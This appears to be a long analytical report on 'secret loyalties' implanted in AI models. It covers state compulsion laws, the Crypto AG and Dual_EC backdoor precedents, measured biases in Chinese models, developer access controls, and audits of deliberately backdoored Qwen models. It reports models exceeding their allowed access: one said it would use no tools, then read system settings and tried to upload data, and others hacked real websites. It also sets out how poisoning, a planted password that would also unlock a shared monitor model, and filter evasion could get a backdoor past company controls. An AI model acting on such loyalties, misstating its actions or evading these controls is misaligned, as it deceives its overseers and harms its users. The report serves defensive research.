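| Likeliest way to discover it | Unusual logins or altered files | A court challenge, a leak or outside testing |

### What the laws allow

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, passed in 2017, requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to request such help. Anyone who obstructs the work or leaks its secrets faces up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases.

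Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law does not mention altering products, and lawyers disagree about how far it reaches. In 2018 the telecoms company Huawei relied on an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which concluded that the law does not empower the state to make equipment manufacturers plant backdoors. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, answered that the wording matters less than what the authorities can do in practice, because no independent court would stop them. Jeremy Daum, who runs a translation project for Chinese law, thinks foreign critics read too much into Article 7 but agrees that the authorities have other ways to pressure a company.

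Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows a minister to give a telecommunications company, in Britain or abroad, a technical capability notice. The company must then maintain the technical means to help with warrants, which can include removing encryption it applied itself. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the company may not disclose it without permission.

In January 2025 the Home Office reportedly gave Apple such a notice, covering the encrypted iCloud data of users anywhere in the world. The *Washington Post* revealed it the next month. Apple stopped offering its strongest iCloud encryption to new users in Britain and challenged the notice at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which in April refused the government's request to keep even the bare details of the case secret. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain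 had agreed to drop the demand. In October the *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office had issued a second notice, limited to British users' data.

A rich company with a powerful government behind it could therefore resist. The first notice also stayed secret for only a few weeks. A smaller developer might have complied quietly. But the case concerned access to stored data, and notices are meant to make warrants workable. A minister who used one to make a model favour the British government would be stretching the law a long way.

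American orders also mostly concern information. The FBI can demand customer records through a national security letter and usually forbids the recipient to mention it. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government direct communications companies to help it secretly collect foreigners' messages. In 2024, Congress widened the range of companies covered, and civil liberties groups dispute how far the new definition extends.

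The closest American case to a government forcing a developer to change its product was public. In February 2016, a magistrate ordered Apple to write software that would disable the passcode protections on a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple argued that the All Writs Act of 1789, which the court relied on, did not give the court that power. The FBI dropped the case after someone else unlocked the phone, so no higher court settled the question.

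Nobody has publicly shown that a government used any of these Chinese, British or American powers to alter an AI model. This is only limited reassurance, because the secrecy duties could keep such a case from becoming public.

A government can also pressure a developer as a customer. In February 2026 the US Defense Department wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. It threatened to stop doing business with the company and to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry. Anthropic refused, and the department designated it a supply-chain risk. This was an open dispute over terms of use, with no suggestion of a hidden loyalty, but a company with less money or public support might have given in.

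### Crypto AG

The longest-running precedent involved government ownership of Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments. Its founder, Boris Hagelin, had cooperated informally with American intelligence since the 1950s. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, bought the company for about $5.75 million and hid their ownership behind a law firm in Liechtenstein. Crypto AG then sold secure machines to friendly governments and weakened ones to most others, whose messages the two agencies could read.

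Only a few managers knew, and most of the engineers believed they were building secure machines. This sometimes caused trouble. In the late 1970s one engineer, Mengia Caflisch, helped design an algorithm so strong that American codebreakers worried they could not break it. The factory had put it into 50 machines before executives noticed and stopped production.

The BND sold its share in 1993, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018. Suspicions had become public long before then. In 1992, Iran imprisoned a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, for nine months, although he knew nothing about the arrangement. In 1995, the *Baltimore Sun* published an investigation that drew on accounts from former employees. The company denied the allegations, and many customers kept buying. Conclusive proof came only in February 2020, when the *Washington Post* and two European broadcasters reported on the CIA's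 own history of the operation.

Some people did talk, but they could not prove what they said. An engineer who suspected that an AI model served a government might also be unable to prove it, particularly without access to the training data.

### Dual_EC

In the second precedent, the state influenced a technical standard and paid a company to use it. Encryption depends on numbers that outsiders cannot predict. America's National Security Agency developed Dual_EC, a method of generating these numbers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US technical standards, approved it in 2006.

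The method used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. It multiplied each point by a hidden number s, then took its output from sQ and the next hidden number from sP. Anyone who knew a number d such that P = dQ could multiply sQ by d to get sP, which gave them the next hidden number and all later output. The generator discarded 16 bits of each output, but that left only 65,536 possibilities to try. Whoever chose the points could have kept d, and outsiders had no practical way to find out whether they had.

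Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility in 2007. RSA Security, an American company, had made Dual_EC the default in its widely used encryption software in 2004 and kept it as the default until 2013. In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents from Edward Snowden indicated the NSA had deliberately weakened the standard. NIST advised people to stop using it and removed it from its recommendations in 2014. In December 2013, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC the default. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

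Other attackers later exploited the same design. In 2012 intruders replaced the point Q in Juniper Networks firewalls with one of their own, and the company did not disclose the tampering until 2015. A government that made a developer build a loyalty into a model would run a similar risk if a rival learned what activated it.

Neither operation needed a legal order. Both weaknesses, like the code added to SolarWinds' software, were also more predictable than a trained loyalty. The two cases are evidence of what governments will attempt and how long it can stay hidden in a trusted product.

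### State influence over Chinese developers

Chinese companies make many of the most widely used open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In a November 2026 report, the chairmen of the House's Homeland Security and China committees write that leading Chinese developers keep operating at a heavy loss with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power, and that AI developers increasingly "answer to Beijing" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). This gives Chinese officials leverage, but it is not evidence that they have used it to request hidden behaviour.

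Large American companies use Chinese models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises the House chairmen's findings on Airbnb, where an assistant built on Alibaba's Qwen models handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. Anysphere built its main coding model on one from Moonshot AI, but this became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. Customers of such a product may not know which government could have pressured the underlying model's developer.

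#### Alignment that the law openly requires

China openly requires some political alignment from AI models. Its rules for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, ban content that incites subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system. Models must also uphold "core socialist values" and pass security reviews, according to the news agency IANS in *Chinese AI Models Face Global Trust Deficit Due to Censorship* (2026).

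The rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (anoni.net community, 2026) found no provision specifically about publishing weights. But if a developer trains one model for both the Chinese and foreign markets, foreign users will get the same alignment as users in China.

*DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report by the House Select Committee on China, accuses DeepSeek of covertly manipulating results to fit party propaganda, as Chinese law requires. The manipulation is only partly covert, because anyone can read the rules and test the model for their effects, though a user abroad who receives a slanted answer probably gets no warning. The principal is known and its purpose is published, so this compulsion is a poor example of a secret loyalty.

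#### Bias that outsiders have measured

There is strong evidence of political bias in Chinese models. The US government's NIST found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American reference models did. NIST later tested models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic. In one comparison, the answers of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points, as did DeepSeek's.

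A study in *PNAS Nexus*, summarised by the anoni.net community, tested Chinese and foreign models on 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused to answer more often, and their answers were shorter and less accurate. All the models refused more often when asked in Chinese, but the language made less difference than the developer's country.

The bias is uneven, however. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, asked models hundreds of sensitive questions in several languages, and some models criticised Beijing freely. GLM-5.3 Flash, for example, said that China violates human rights and referred to extensive documentation. If the government wanted every Chinese model to defend it abroad, it has not succeeded.

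NIST also found that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those based on American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. This is a security weakness that any attacker can exploit, not only the Chinese state.

#### Evidence of a hidden loyalty

More worryingly, several tests have found that some Chinese models write less secure code for people Beijing dislikes. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 27.2% of the time when a request mentioned Tibet, compared with 19% when it did not. FDD (2025), an American think tank, attributes the pattern to the model's own biases because the flaws appeared only after its visible reasoning had ended. That timing does not show whether anyone intended the flaws.

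*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) reports a stricter experiment. Luria's company, Hirundo, had Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder write the same web service repeatedly, changing only the customer named in the system prompt. Hirundo then attacked the 190 apps written for each main customer with ready-made exploits, which succeeded against 70% of those for an American defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. When the customer was a Hong Kong democracy group, nearly half the apps let any logged-in user read everyone's private data, compared with about a third for a neutral customer. Telling the model to write secure code did not close the gap between the American contractor and the neutral customer.

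Hirundo then trained the political alignment out of the model, and its three main gaps disappeared. One explanation is that political training taught the model a general hostility to certain groups, which spread to the code it wrote without anyone planning it. Betley and colleagues' experiment with insecure code shows that such side effects happen. But one gap for the American contractor remained in a further comparison.

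The study covers one model and one task, which Hirundo selected because it had shown the clearest gap among 11. Hirundo also sells repairs for models like this one. Luria calls the earlier findings "early evidence of backdoors", but Hirundo acknowledges in the study's appendix that it cannot tell whether anyone created the gap deliberately. Without evidence of intent, the study measures a bias that could benefit a state but does not demonstrate a secret loyalty.

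Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026) describes an incident from October 2026, when Cohere, a Canadian AI company that competes with Alibaba, was testing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on a cybersecurity task. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools. It then listed the files in a temporary folder, read the machine's network settings and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing. Cohere's isolated test environment blocked the request.

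Outside researchers thought this apparent spying was more likely a quirk of training. A model that had learned from many examples of code using Alibaba's servers might reproduce one at random. The file contained only placeholder text, the behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, and the model behaved normally when Cohere repeated the prompt. Cohere still could not rule out intent.

The chairmen's report warns that Chinese models' behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. This warrants closer scrutiny, but the public findings do not identify any model that a government ordered a developer to make secretly loyal. The report has a classified annex, so officials may have evidence that outsiders cannot assess.

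Developers have answered little of this directly. As of 1 November 2026, the anoni.net community had found no reply from the Qwen team to Hirundo's measurements and no independent replication of them. China's foreign ministry has said that the government never requires companies to collect or store data illegally. Gao and Huang (2026), in *GT investigates*, present American security warnings as an attempt to scare customers away from Chinese open models. They write for *Global Times*, a state newspaper, so their article is closer to a government's answer than a developer's.

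A government can also gain influence without ordering a developer to do anything. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, argues that widespread adoption of Chinese systems gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage and carries its ideology abroad "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". The effect on a customer could be much the same as if there had been an order, but investigators would find no secret instruction.

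### What published weights make possible

When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can download the model, question it as often as they like without the developer knowing, compare it with earlier versions, and alter it. Interpretic AI judged that Qwen3.8-27B censored 98 of 113 sensitive questions and that Interpretic's edited version censored four, although a language model did the grading. A government cannot change a copy that a customer has already downloaded. But if it compelled a company to alter a closed model that runs on the company's own servers, every customer could receive the altered version the same day.

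Nobody can easily inspect a model's weights for anomalies, according to *War on the Rocks*. Developers rarely publish the training data that might explain them. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, tested ways to switch off backdoors in 16 small models by adjusting their internal activity as they ran. A general method worked no better than random adjustments. A method based on the trigger worked better, but a user who suspected a backdoor would not know the trigger.

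Running a downloaded model on isolated servers would stop it from sending files to Beijing, but it would not protect the customer from insecure code the model writes, because the customer uses that code outside the isolated system.

Chinese customers have similar worries about American products. On 8 July 2026 China's industry ministry warned that certain versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had a suspected backdoor that could leak users' locations and device identifiers. Two days later Alibaba banned its staff from using the tool, according to Huxiu's *Claude Code安全漏洞加速国产AI编程工具替代进程，阿里Qoder等受益* (2026). The warning concerned possible data leaks rather than secret loyalties in the model. Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, so Chinese users could look for such loyalties only by testing the model's behaviour.

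## Access controls and training records tested against each actor

A company can make a secret loyalty harder to implant by limiting who can change a model, requiring a second person to approve changes, and keeping records that nobody can quietly rewrite. Security teams have long used most of these measures to protect ordinary software. There is little public evidence of how well the measures would stop someone from implanting a loyalty, so the judgements below are based mainly on which permissions each actor would hold.

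### Limiting what each person can do

Under least-privilege access, employees have only the permissions their current work requires. An engineer who cleans web text can edit the cleaning code but not the post-training examples, and a researcher who needs the weights for a week loses access when the week ends. Without these limits, people keep old permissions when they change projects, and an intruder who steals an employee's password gains all the permissions that employee has accumulated. In August 2026 OpenAI cut back standing privileges, the permissions an account holds all the time, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

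Restricting access to training data and weights stops a lone employee whose job doesn't involve them, but not a post-training researcher, who has to edit the data to do the job. It slows a foreign intelligence service, which must reach particular people instead of anyone on the staff. Executives can usually get around the restrictions by having someone grant them access or by giving the task to an employee who already has it. A government that compels the company to cooperate doesn't need access of its own.

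### A second person's approval

Two-person approval means no one can make a sensitive change alone. Banerjee and Aarne recommend it for edits to training datasets, updates to the code that filters them, and new model releases. Before a release, they also want an independent check that the model going into service is the authorised version. A log should then record who approved it, what tests it went through and how the company intended it to behave.

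Requiring a second person to approve changes is probably the strongest control against a lone employee, who has no accomplice to give that approval. But the employee may still deceive an honest colleague, especially one who approves dozens of routine changes a day. The rule also fails if the second approver can be an AI agent that takes instructions from the first person. Because agents write most of the code at some companies, those companies will be strongly tempted to let agents approve it too.

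If a second person must approve each change, a foreign state has to recruit two people or deceive one of them, and each approach to an employee gives someone another chance to report it. The rule only slightly delays an executive who can choose the approver, but it does create a witness whose name is on the record.

### Logs that nobody can rewrite

An administrator can edit an ordinary log file, so the people best placed to tamper with a model may also be able to erase the evidence. One remedy is write-once storage, which accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones. Another is to include a hash of each entry in the next one. Altering an entry would change its hash, which would no longer match the copy in the next entry. To hide the change, the person would have to rewrite every later entry, and anyone who had kept a copy of the latest hash would still notice.

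A log does not block anything, but it may deter a lone employee, who can expect investigators to find their name in it. It deters a state less, because it may show only a stolen account or a recruit the state is willing to lose. An executive who gives instructions in conversation might not appear in it, as at FTX, where the log showed an engineer's name and not Bankman-Fried's.

Someone also has to examine the records. *Anthropic Risk Report*, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report about its own risks, describes a test in which the company's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed its old records on a large scale, after similar trouble at OpenAI. If incidents this conspicuous can go unnoticed, a few altered training examples could too.

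### Records of where the data came from

A provenance record for training data lists where each item came from and everything that happened to it afterwards. For web text, Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording a stable address and the time of collection. For synthetic data, the company should record which model produced it, since a model may pass on traits through examples that look harmless. They also recommend recording every filter and edit, and scrutinizing data from outside suppliers more closely. Those suppliers might provide a history of everyone who had handled the data.

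If a company records the origin of every training file, it can refuse to train on any file without a record. An insider would then have to submit extra data openly or invent an origin for it. The company could also periodically recalculate the hashes of its datasets and compare them with earlier hashes stored elsewhere to detect changes to existing files.

A record of where data came from doesn't show that the data is harmless. Harmful training data can pass screening even when the screeners know what to look for. The records are therefore most useful after someone discovers a suspect file and the company needs to find out which models trained on it.

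Provenance records slow a lone employee and leave evidence against them. If a state poisons public web pages, the records show only the pages' addresses. An executive could commission data for a project that appears legitimate, and every entry in the record would be accurate except perhaps the stated purpose.

The filters also need protection, because someone who weakened one would not have to touch the data. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known bad examples that a working filter should catch. If the examples get through, someone may have tampered with the filter.

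### Signed models and checks on the one in use

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. A company can sign each version of a model it approves and set its servers to reject anything unsigned. Banerjee and Aarne write that hardware would ideally also enforce regular checks that the deployed model's hash matches the approved one, since an intruder who controlled a server's software could make it report a false result.

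These measures stop a lone employee or a foreign intruder from swapping the model, unless the attacker obtains the signing key or can switch off the checks. They can also protect the system prompt. A server that rejected unsigned prompts would have blocked the unauthorised change to Grok's prompt in May 2025. But an executive may be able to order someone to sign a substitute model, and a government that compelled the company to cooperate would get its loyal model signed through the normal process.

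A signature also does not detect a loyalty implanted during training, because the company would sign the finished model without knowing the loyalty was there. Banerjee and Aarne propose making training runs exactly repeatable, so that auditors could rerun one and compare the results. Two runs on the same data can now produce different weights even if nobody tampers with them, so an auditor who found a difference could not tell whether tampering had caused it.

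### Davidson's Plans A, B and C

In 2026 Tom Davidson described three situations a company might be in, depending on which of these controls it had. In Plan A, the company prevents anyone from swapping a widely used model or its prompt, audits the trained model, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all the data used in training. Plan B is the same without the data record. In Plan C, the company only audits its models.

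A company in Plan C is vulnerable to the simplest attack, which is to swap the model after the auditors have finished. Davidson points out that better auditing techniques can't help here, because this is purely a security problem. When he wrote, he suspected that frontier companies were in this position and hoped that would change.

In Plan B the attacker has to tamper with the training instead, which is more difficult, but the defenders don't know what data went into the model. Davidson doubts that they could reliably prevent catastrophic poisoning, and thinks a company should accept Plan B only while it builds the data record. In Plan A, defenders can search the complete record before training and give it to the auditors afterwards. Even then, an attacker might succeed by practising against the company's filters, or by using access to a half-trained model to design data for the rest of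 the run. Davidson suggests keeping details of the filters from most staff, and accepting data produced during training only after someone has traced and vetted it.

He thinks companies will more likely than not have reached Plan A by the time poisoning could be catastrophic, since AI that capable could also speed up the engineering. But if superhuman AI arrives within a few years, he expects Plan B. He would therefore put about 55% of additional research effort into Plan B, 40% into Plan A and 5% into Plan C.

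The plans are more useful for defending against employees and intruders than against executives. Under Plan A, the record would include any data a chief executive had poisoned, but the record would help only if someone independent of the executive examined it.

### Where companies stand now

#### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and its strongest wording on insiders is among the recommendations. Once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate research, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even malicious insiders with the highest access would get little help in causing a catastrophe. This would probably require controls or monitoring that restrict everyone "up to and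 including the company's CEO". The recommendation also covers unauthorised changes to models, so it is directly relevant to secret loyalties.

But Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. It plans instead to reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would collect logs of all critical development work in one place. AI systems would then search the logs for security threats, worrying behaviour by insiders, and training data that conflicts with the published constitution for its models. This would take the company some way towards Plan A, although Anthropic's wording does not require the logs to be tamper-proof.

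According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's roadmap gave 1 January 2027 as the date for "moving towards" that state, so in December 2026 it was still a goal. Mowshowitz calls version 3.0 of the policy, on which the current version builds, "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

Anthropic says that in May 2025 it also removed sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard had to withstand. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that theft by them would not greatly affect the risks the standard addressed. For automated research, the company was more concerned about sabotage by AI systems acting on their own. Neither reason addresses an employee who deliberately changes what a model is loyal to.

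#### Access by Anthropic's contractors

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed two failures on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on its models. One was that the filters against biological weapons questions were off for 133 million chats (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Anthropic took eleven months to notice, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of the report. In its previous report, Anthropic had not considered these platforms a source of risk.

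The other failure was in access control. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that contractors were misusing its models. The company confirmed that a few people at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software use a model. They used the key outside their assigned work, on models including Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable. The Next Web reports that the route remained usable for several weeks.

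Nothing in these accounts suggests that the contractors altered a model. But their employers help produce training data, which makes those firms attractive targets for a state. Least-privilege access controls should have confined the contractors to their assigned models, and monitoring should have revealed the misuse before a tip did.

#### OpenAI's controls

OpenAI at first described its safeguards against insiders only in general terms. In a statement for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) mentioned significant investments in protecting its research systems and unreleased weights from insider threats. OpenAI published a fuller account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, on 18 November 2026, after a July incident in which isolated computing environments failed to contain its models.

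The November account divides the controls into three stages: research, internal use and external release. OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, and most other uses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI trains its frontier models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet.

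OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every job in which a research model produces output, including those that generate training material. The system can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and if it fails, the models stop too. The checks on signed models should also stop models from running when the checks fail, because an intruder could otherwise get an unapproved model into service by crashing the check.

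These controls mainly address models that misbehave. They would make it harder for an employee to run an unrecorded experiment, but stopping a model doesn't reveal whether someone edited its training data. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, comes closer by arguing that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. If that documentation covered who supplied and changed the data, it could become part of the record that Plan A requires.

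The risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to released models, but to internal ones only where the risk comes from circumventing oversight. A secretly loyal agent that helped to train its successors could do damage without ever being released, so whether the process covers it depends on how broadly OpenAI interprets that exception.

These documents don't show that either company has reached Plan A. They also don't show whether either has moved from Plan C to Plan B, since a company could check its deployed models against signed copies without announcing it. Both have clearly increased their monitoring, but the documents neither confirm nor refute Davidson's guess.

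### Monitoring what people ask of AI agents

Banerjee's proposal to monitor the instructions that people give to AI research agents assumes that most implanters will need such agents and will have to instruct them in readable language. Its great advantage is that the volume of instructions is manageable. Suppose that 2,000 employees each send 50 requests a day, or 100,000 in total. If an automated monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, reviewers would have 100 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, these would take about 17 hours, or a day's work for two people. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1%, the company would need about 21 reviewers. These figures are invented, but they suggest that people could read every flagged request, which they do not come close to doing with the agents' own activity.

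Deciding which requests are sinister would be harder. Safety researchers build models with hidden loyalties to study them, as Lamerton and Roger did, so the most alarming request in the log might come from the team trying to prevent such loyalties. An implanter might also pretend to be doing that research. A company could deal with this by registering such experiments in advance and keeping the resulting models and data away from its products.

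The monitoring must also cover every agent. The contractors with the API key were using models in ways Anthropic had not assigned, and the August risk report describes an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. A foreign state could do the technical work on its own computers and give its recruit a finished dataset, so the recruit might never send a revealing request.

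Davidson also warns that an attacker might have planted a password that makes a model obey any instruction. If the company used the same model as its monitor, the attacker could use the password to control the monitor too. Using another developer's model as the monitor would reduce this risk, but that developer might then see confidential research.

Banerjee does not specify who should read the records. Security staff could review most employees' requests, but if they report to the chief executive, they would have trouble investigating the chief executive's own. An executive might also claim that those requests were too confidential to log. The monitoring would therefore work best against a lone employee and less well against a state with its own experts. It would work against an executive only if the executive could not dismiss the person reading the records.

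Whoever reads employees' conversations with an AI assistant gains power over the staff. Employees may ask it about an illness, a dispute with a manager or how to report misconduct. An executive with access to these records could identify a potential whistleblower before that person had told anyone. To limit this, the company could restrict searches to evidence of tampering, delete irrelevant records after a fixed period, and log every search so that someone else can check why it was done.

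### What the controls cost

Banerjee and Aarne say that many of these measures reduce productivity enough to discourage companies from adopting them. If a team makes 200 sensitive changes a week and each review takes 15 minutes, reviewers spend 50 hours a week on them, and work may stop while people wait for approval. A company in a close race with its rivals might exempt urgent changes, which would give an implanter a reason to make a change look urgent.

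Restricting information has drawbacks for safety as well as speed. Until July 2026, Anthropic planned to share complete risk reports with all regular-clearance staff. It now promises them to at least 200 employees, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. This makes spying harder, but it also means fewer employees can notice if something in the full report is wrong.

How much storage the company needs depends on what it records. Banerjee and Aarne describe a full record of training that could include the weights before and after every step, the data used and the random numbers involved, but they warn that it would probably be too large to be practical. At 2 bytes per parameter, the weights of a model with 5 trillion parameters take up 10 terabytes. Saving them at each of 100,000 steps would require a million terabytes, while saving them every thousand steps would require 1,000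 terabytes. At about 4 bytes per token, 100 trillion tokens of training text take up 400 terabytes. On these assumptions, the data record that separates Plan A from Plan B would need relatively little space, although images, video and intermediate versions would add a good deal.

Permanent records can also conflict with privacy. If a company trains on its users' conversations and keeps them in write-once storage, it can't delete a conversation when a user asks. It could instead keep the text in erasable storage and permanently store only the hash and origin. Auditors could then confirm that nobody had altered the remaining data, but they could no longer examine what had been deleted.

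### Who controls the controls

Each measure depends on people who run it, and an implanter can try to become, recruit or give orders to one of them.

| Control | Weak point | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Least-privilege access | Administrators who grant permissions, and managers who can demand exceptions | Permissions that expire, and a separate team to review exceptions |
| Two-person approval | Whoever chooses the approver | Approvers from another part of the company, whom the requester cannot select |
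| Tamper-resistant logs | Whoever decides what to log and who may read it | A copy outside the company |
| Provenance records | Staff who can enter a false origin | Automatic entries, and spot checks against the original source |
| Signed models | Holders of the signing key | A key split among several people |
| Checks on the deployed model | Engineers who can switch off the check or edit the list of approved models | Hardware that enforces the check, and a second team that keeps the list |

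A state with enough time will look for these people. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that teams from US intelligence agencies try to break into AI companies' systems as an exercise. This would give better evidence of how the controls perform than a written policy.

### What it would take to bind a chief executive

A chief executive is difficult to constrain because most of the people in the table's middle column work for them. Under Anthropic's policy, for example, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on what to develop or release. They must inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, but need their explicit approval only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparison with the risks from other developers. The chief executive cannot rewrite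 the policy alone, because changes need the board's approval.

To constrain a chief executive, a company would first have to remove the executive's permission to edit data, weights or logs, which is easy because the job doesn't require it. The company would also have to send every exception the executive requested to someone the executive doesn't control, and give an outside custodian the latest hash of the logs each day so that nobody could later rewrite the logs unnoticed.

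A company could split the signing key among five people so that any three can sign a model. If only two of the five reported to the chief executive, at least one of the other three would have to consent before a model could go into service. This would fail if the chief executive could replace those three, so the company would need a rule that someone else appoints them.

An executive could still get a secretly loyal model approved by deceiving the key holders. The key holders would see a model that had passed its tests, with training data from an approved project, and might have no reason to refuse. The controls would force the executive to leave a record and mislead more people, but the key holders would need other evidence to detect the loyalty. A government that compels the company could also order the key holders to approve the model, unless enough of them lived where it could not compel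 them.

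## Audits of the finished model and what auditors must know

If someone gets a secret loyalty past a company's access controls, auditors may still find it in the finished model. In a black-box audit they see only the model's answers, while in a white-box audit they can also inspect its weights and its internal activity as it runs. Both are easier when auditors suspect a particular principal (the person or group the model is loyal to), because a loyal model may behave normally whenever its principal has nothing at stake.

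### Comparing a suspect with similar people

Auditors who suspect that a model favours a particular head of government can write ordinary tasks in which that leader has something to gain or lose, such as summarising a corruption report or assessing a bid from a company the leader owns. They then copy each task, changing only the leader's name to that of a leader of a similar country. If the model softens the report only when it names the suspected favourite, the auditors have evidence of favouritism. Hirundo's experiment with Qwen3-Coder used a similar method, changing only the customer's name.

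Auditors need other names for comparison because models don't treat everyone alike, even without a secret loyalty. A model has far more information about a president than about a junior minister, and some of it may be justifiably unflattering. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* therefore recommends looking for differences that go beyond the model's usual variation between people or organisations.

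Small differences take many trials to establish. If a model approves a bid in 62 of 100 trials when the suspect owns the company, and in 50 of 100 when someone else does, the standard error of that 12-point gap is about 7 points, so the gap could well be due to chance. With the same percentages over 1,000 trials each, the standard error falls to about 2 points and chance becomes a very poor explanation. Rare behaviour is even harder to find. If a loyalty affects one conversation in 1,000, auditors who run 100 conversations have about a 10% chance of seeing it.

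An audit's result also depends on whom the auditors compare with the principal. Lamerton and Roger tested a version of their model, trained without contrasting examples, on eight politicians other than its principal. It favoured one of them in 9 of 17 conversations and another in none of 11. Auditors who compared the principal with the first politician would have seen a much smaller gap than those who used the second. The same version also misfired in 39 of 100 conversations where the user wanted to act against the principal, so auditors might not have been sure whether it favoured or opposed the principal.

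### Questioning models known to hide a loyalty

Lamerton and Roger also measured how often black-box auditors would find a loyalty that was known to be present. They implanted their narrow loyalty to one politician in three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model, with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

The researchers ran the audits at five levels of auditor knowledge. At each level, they put 10 prompts to the model three times in each of five ways, for 150 answers. They simply asked the model whom it served, started an answer for it to continue, started a private note for it to continue, dropped the chat format, or let the model write both sides of the conversation. The table shows the share of answers that revealed the loyalty.

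| What the auditors knew | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion | Untrained versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2. They can also have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3. As level 2, plus what activates this loyalty | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4. As level 2, plus who the principal is | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% | 0% |
| 5. Both the principal and what activates the loyalty | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% | 0% |

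Knowing what activated the loyalty did not help without the principal's name, which helped a little on its own. Each cell had only 150 answers, so the zeros are compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%.

Even these rates overstate what auditors could do in practice. A language model scored each answer against a description of the real loyalty, and the researchers then checked by hand the 106 answers it had flagged and found that only 71 were genuine. Models questioned this way often invent hidden objectives, and real auditors would have no description of the loyalty to help them tell which confessions were true.

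False alarms were a bigger problem with Petri, an automated auditor that invents scenarios and holds whole conversations with the model. Petri ran 20 audits of each model at each level. The loyalty never appeared at the first three levels. At the fifth, it appeared in 40% to 50% of conversations. But the untrained version of the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70%, so anyone judging by that rate alone would have flagged the wrong model.

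Lamerton and Roger then tested the comparison method on the 7-billion-parameter model by repeating the fifth-level audit with the names of four other politicians. In direct questioning, 18% of answers revealed a loyalty to the real principal, against 4% to 8% for the others. Petri's scores also set the real principal apart on three of four measures. But when the researchers repeated the Petri comparison at the fourth level, where the auditor knew the name but not the activating conditions, they found no meaningful difference, so comparison confirmed the loyalty only for someone who already knew nearly everything about it.

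### Reading the training data instead

Inspecting the training data worked better, and it did not require auditors to suspect anyone in particular. Lamerton and Roger trained three more versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on datasets in which poisoned conversations made up 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the total. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, read 100 random conversations from each dataset and rate each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was as training data. The instructions did not mention loyalties or politicians.

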